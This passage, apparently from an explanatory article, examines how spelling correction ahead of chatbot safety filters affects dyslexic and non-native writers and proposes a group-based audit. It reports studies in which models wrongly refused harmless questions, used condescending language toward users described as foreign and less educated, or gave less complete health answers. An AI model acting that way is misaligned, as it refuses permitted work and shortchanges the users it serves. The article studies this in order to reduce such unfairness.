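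**A miscorrection changes the request.** Picking "bomb" could get a harmless question blocked, like the correction to "Lise" in the earlier example. A miscorrection can also lead to a useless answer without a refusal. Pedler's daughter, writing about an uninhabitable room, accepted a spell checker's suggestion of "inedible". A chatbot given that word might offer advice about food. The wrong-refusal rate leaves out such answers, so the tester has to count changed requests separately.

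**The system adds extra steps.** It might ask "Did you mean balm or bomb?" before it answers. Suppose two people each send 20 messages a day, and the system asks about 1% of the first person's messages and 15% of the second's. The first person gets one question every five days, and the second gets three a day. Choosing from a list of similar words can also be hard for a dyslexic reader, as the "inedible" example shows. If a person gives up at this point, the records don't show a refusal.

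The remedies for these harms conflict. Asking writers more questions prevents miscorrections but adds steps. Leaving every uncertain word alone avoids both problems but doesn't prevent wrong refusals of the original text. A developer who reports only one of the three harms can improve that figure while making another harm worse.

### How correction could help these writers

Correction may also be fairer than leaving the text alone. If a filter flags harmless messages because of their spelling, a good corrector would most help the people who misspell most. A corrector that takes "dry skin" into account would change "bom" to "balm", leaving nothing in the question for the filter to block.

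Correcting users' spelling could also improve the answers they get. Typing errors lower models' performance on many ordinary tasks, and a model may respond differently to someone whose writing suggests little education. Correcting the text before the model reads it would remove one sign of that. Giving the corrected copy only to the filter is safer in most cases, but the answers would not improve because the model would still read the original. One compromise is to show users the corrected message and let them choose whether to send it.

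But correcting spelling could leave much of the difference in place, because grammar, vocabulary and a stated nationality would remain as cues. Some users also don't want a system to standardise their writing. Sperduti and Moreo point out that researchers who study language in society regard nonstandard spellings as variations and think the word "misspelling" expresses a prejudice against the writer.

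Whether correction helps a group depends on how many wrong refusals it prevents and how many it creates for that group. An average over all users doesn't show this, because a corrector may work well on one-letter slips and badly on phonetic spellings.

### What the nearest studies varied

The best-known evidence of unequal refusals comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The study put different short biographies of the user before the questions without changing the questions. The table shows how often each model failed to choose an answer.

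| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| American, highly educated | 3.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| American, less educated | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Only Claude refused much more often, and only when the user was both foreign and less educated. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation occurs, although it answered the same question when the prompt included no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Claude's accuracy on science questions also fell, from 95.6% with no biography to 69.3% for a less educated Iranian.

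The study shows that a model can treat people differently because of who they seem to be, but it doesn't show an effect of misspelling. The non-native biographies imitated learners' grammar and stated that the person's English was limited. One biography of a less educated American used informal spellings such as "schoolin'", yet Claude refused that category of user slightly less often than users with no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. A model with a memory feature might still pick up similar information from earlier conversations.

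A second study, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), measured how often 16 open models wrongly refused to say how a certain kind of person would classify a text, such as whether a Muslim or a physically disabled person would find it offensive. Across three tasks, refusal rates averaged 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the White one and 4.2% for the able-bodied one. None of the 15 personas was dyslexic or a non-native speaker.

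These prompts asked the model to speak for a group, which a model could reasonably decline to do. They did not describe the user. The high rate for the White persona suggests that mentioning any race triggered many of the refusals. Refusal rates depended most on the model, then on the task, and then on the persona. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B never did, so auditing one model tells us little about another.

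In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions in patients' messages, partly to imitate people with limited English. This rate puts an error in about 14% of five-letter words. They tested GPT-4 and three open models. The models' advice on whether patients could manage their condition at home changed more often than when the researchers resent the original messages, by 7 percentage points. The share of patients who lost a recommendation to see a clinician rose by 1.9 points.

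In a separate set of 1,333 cases, the same kind of typos reduced the models' diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points. But converting the text to lower case reduced it by 6.3 to 7.7 points, so the loss may have little to do with misspelling in particular. The typos were also unlike the errors people make. A random insertion turned "few" into "feWw", which doesn't follow the sound of the word or show the influence of a first language. Gourabathina and colleagues did not measure refusals, and they name natural human variation as a next step.

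Newer models seem more likely to give incomplete answers than to refuse. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models 60 low-risk health questions in many forms. Some versions used medical terms and clear structure, while others requested the same information in less technical, less organised language. The models answered every version, but left out more key information when the wording suggested that the person knew little about health.

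That difference was small. On a five-point scale of missing information, formal English questions with the less knowledgeable wording scored 0.08 to 0.15 points worse, depending on the model. The study varied wording, not spelling, and models were unlikely to refuse its harmless questions about vaccines or allergies. Xu and colleagues also found that telling models to keep the medical content the same for every user reduced the loss for most of them. Such an instruction could help people whose spelling reveals little schooling, with no risk of miscorrecting their text.

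None of these four studies compared dyslexic or non-native writers' own misspelled messages with correctly spelled versions, or tested spelling correction as a safety measure. Researchers have found that some writers make more errors, that older correctors did worse on the kinds of error those writers make, and that some filters flag more harmless text when it contains noise. Correction could therefore plausibly shift errors onto these writers. Only an audit can show how large that shift would be, or whether a modern corrector would help them on balance.

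### Auditing by group

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 harmless messages. Group A, whose members rarely misspell, sent 8,500 of them, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of those. Group B, whose members often misspell, sent the other 1,500, and the filter wrongly blocks 3%, six times the rate for A. Group A therefore has about 43 wrong blocks and group B has 45. The overall rate of 0.88% looks low, but group B sent 15% of the messages and received 51% of the wrong blocks.

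This comparison doesn't show that spelling is the cause. Group B might ask more often about medicines or immigration law, and those topics could trigger the filter even in perfect English. The tester can tell these explanations apart by running each message through the filter in three versions: as typed, after automatic correction, and in standard spelling that the writer has confirmed. This repeats the paired design, with the confirmed version as the clean copy. The table continues the invented example.

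| Version the filter reads | Group A wrongly blocked | Group B wrongly blocked | Overall | B's share of wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As typed | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.88% | 51% |
| Corrected automatically | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.80% | 68% |
| Spelling confirmed by the writer | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.44% | 41% |

Automatic correction lowers the overall rate here but blocks 54 of group B's messages instead of 45, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss this and adopt it. The bottom row shows that perfect correction would lower B's rate to 1.2%, so the idea is sound but this corrector isn't good enough for B. The remaining difference between 1.2% and 0.3% must have causes other than spelling, such as grammar or topic.

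Group B's share of wrong blocks can mislead when read alone. If B sent half of all messages, it would receive most of the wrong blocks even if its rate were only slightly higher than A's. B's share can also rise while both groups' rates fall, if A's rate falls faster. Reports should give each group's rate first and the share as a supplement.

A useful report would give these figures for every group, with and without correction:

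- **Wrong refusals and blocks:** separate rates for the model and the filter, so that the developer knows which part to fix.
- **Missed harmful messages:** the filter's miss rate and the model's harmful compliance rate. Without them, a developer could eliminate B's wrong blocks by letting every misspelled message through.
- **Changed requests:** the share of messages in which a correction altered the meaning, counted per message so that the figure reflects how many errors each writer makes.
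- **Extra steps:** how often the system asks for confirmation, how long the reply takes, and how many people give up.
- **Answer quality:** how often an answer to a harmless message is correct and complete, judged against what the writer meant.

Testers need to oversample small groups. A random sample of 1,000 messages from this service would contain about 150 from group B, with four or five of them wrongly blocked, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. With 1,500 messages from group B, the range narrows to about 2% to 4%. The tester can collect equal numbers from both groups and weight the results by each group's share of real traffic to calculate the overall rate.

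The number of writers matters as well as the number of messages, because one person tends to repeat the same errors. If each writer contributes m messages, the effective sample size is the total number of messages divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one writer's outcomes are. With 50 messages each from 30 writers and ρ = 0.05, the 1,500 messages carry about as much information as 435 independent ones. Five messages each from 300 writers would give an effective sample size of 1,250.

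"Dyslexic" and "non-native" are also too broad to be the only categories. Pedler reports an estimate that dyslexia affects about 10% of people in some form and about 4% severely, and many adults may have no diagnosis. The tester can ask volunteers about diagnosis, first language and schooling, and give them a short writing task to measure proficiency. The results should also cover people in more than one group, since Claude's high refusal rate appeared only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Guessing a person's group from their spelling would be circular, because the groups would then differ in spelling by definition.

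Participants should write on the devices they normally use, with their usual autocorrect settings. Autocorrect may fix simple errors and turn some others into wrong but correctly spelled words. The test essays behind TOEFL-Spell were written without it, so their mix of errors may differ from that of real chatbot messages.

### Why writers should confirm what they meant

The audit depends on knowing what each message was supposed to say, and other people often can't tell. In the 2015 collection, two annotators who had the full essay supplied the same correction for only 82.6% of the strings that either had marked. They found no plausible correction for 52 misspellings, including "exploish" in a sentence about crops. A chatbot message is usually much shorter than an essay and gives annotators less context.

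Annotators agreed far more often on TOEFL-Spell (95.6%), but that collection left out the essays that were hardest to understand. An audit can make the same mistake. Dropping messages that a stranger cannot read is sensible when a program created the errors, but dropping a real person's message excludes someone the system may be failing. The tester should keep the message and ask the writer what they meant.

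Miscorrections can also go unnoticed when someone other than the writer guesses the intended meaning. An annotator who has just read the corrector's output may find it convincing, especially if it is fluent. If the annotator accepts "inedible" where the writer meant "uninhabitable", the audit counts the miscorrection as a success. A language model acting as judge could make the same error as the corrector, particularly if both come from the same model family.

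Writers should explain what they meant soon after writing a message and before they learn whether the system blocked it. Speaking is easier than rewriting for many dyslexic people, so the tester can record a spoken explanation, type it in standard spelling and read it back to the writer for approval. Learners may prefer to explain in their first language, with an interpreter if necessary. The tester should pay participants for this time and let them withdraw messages that turn out to be private.

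In a live service, a confirmation prompt is easier to check if it gives a word's meaning as well as its spelling. "Do you want to make a balm, a cream for the skin?" is easier than a choice between "balm" and "bomb". The prompt should also let users say that neither guess is right, and include a button that reads it aloud. Testers should try such prompts with dyslexic and non-native users and measure how often they confirm the wrong meaning, since a mistaken confirmation would make the system more confident in a wrong guess.
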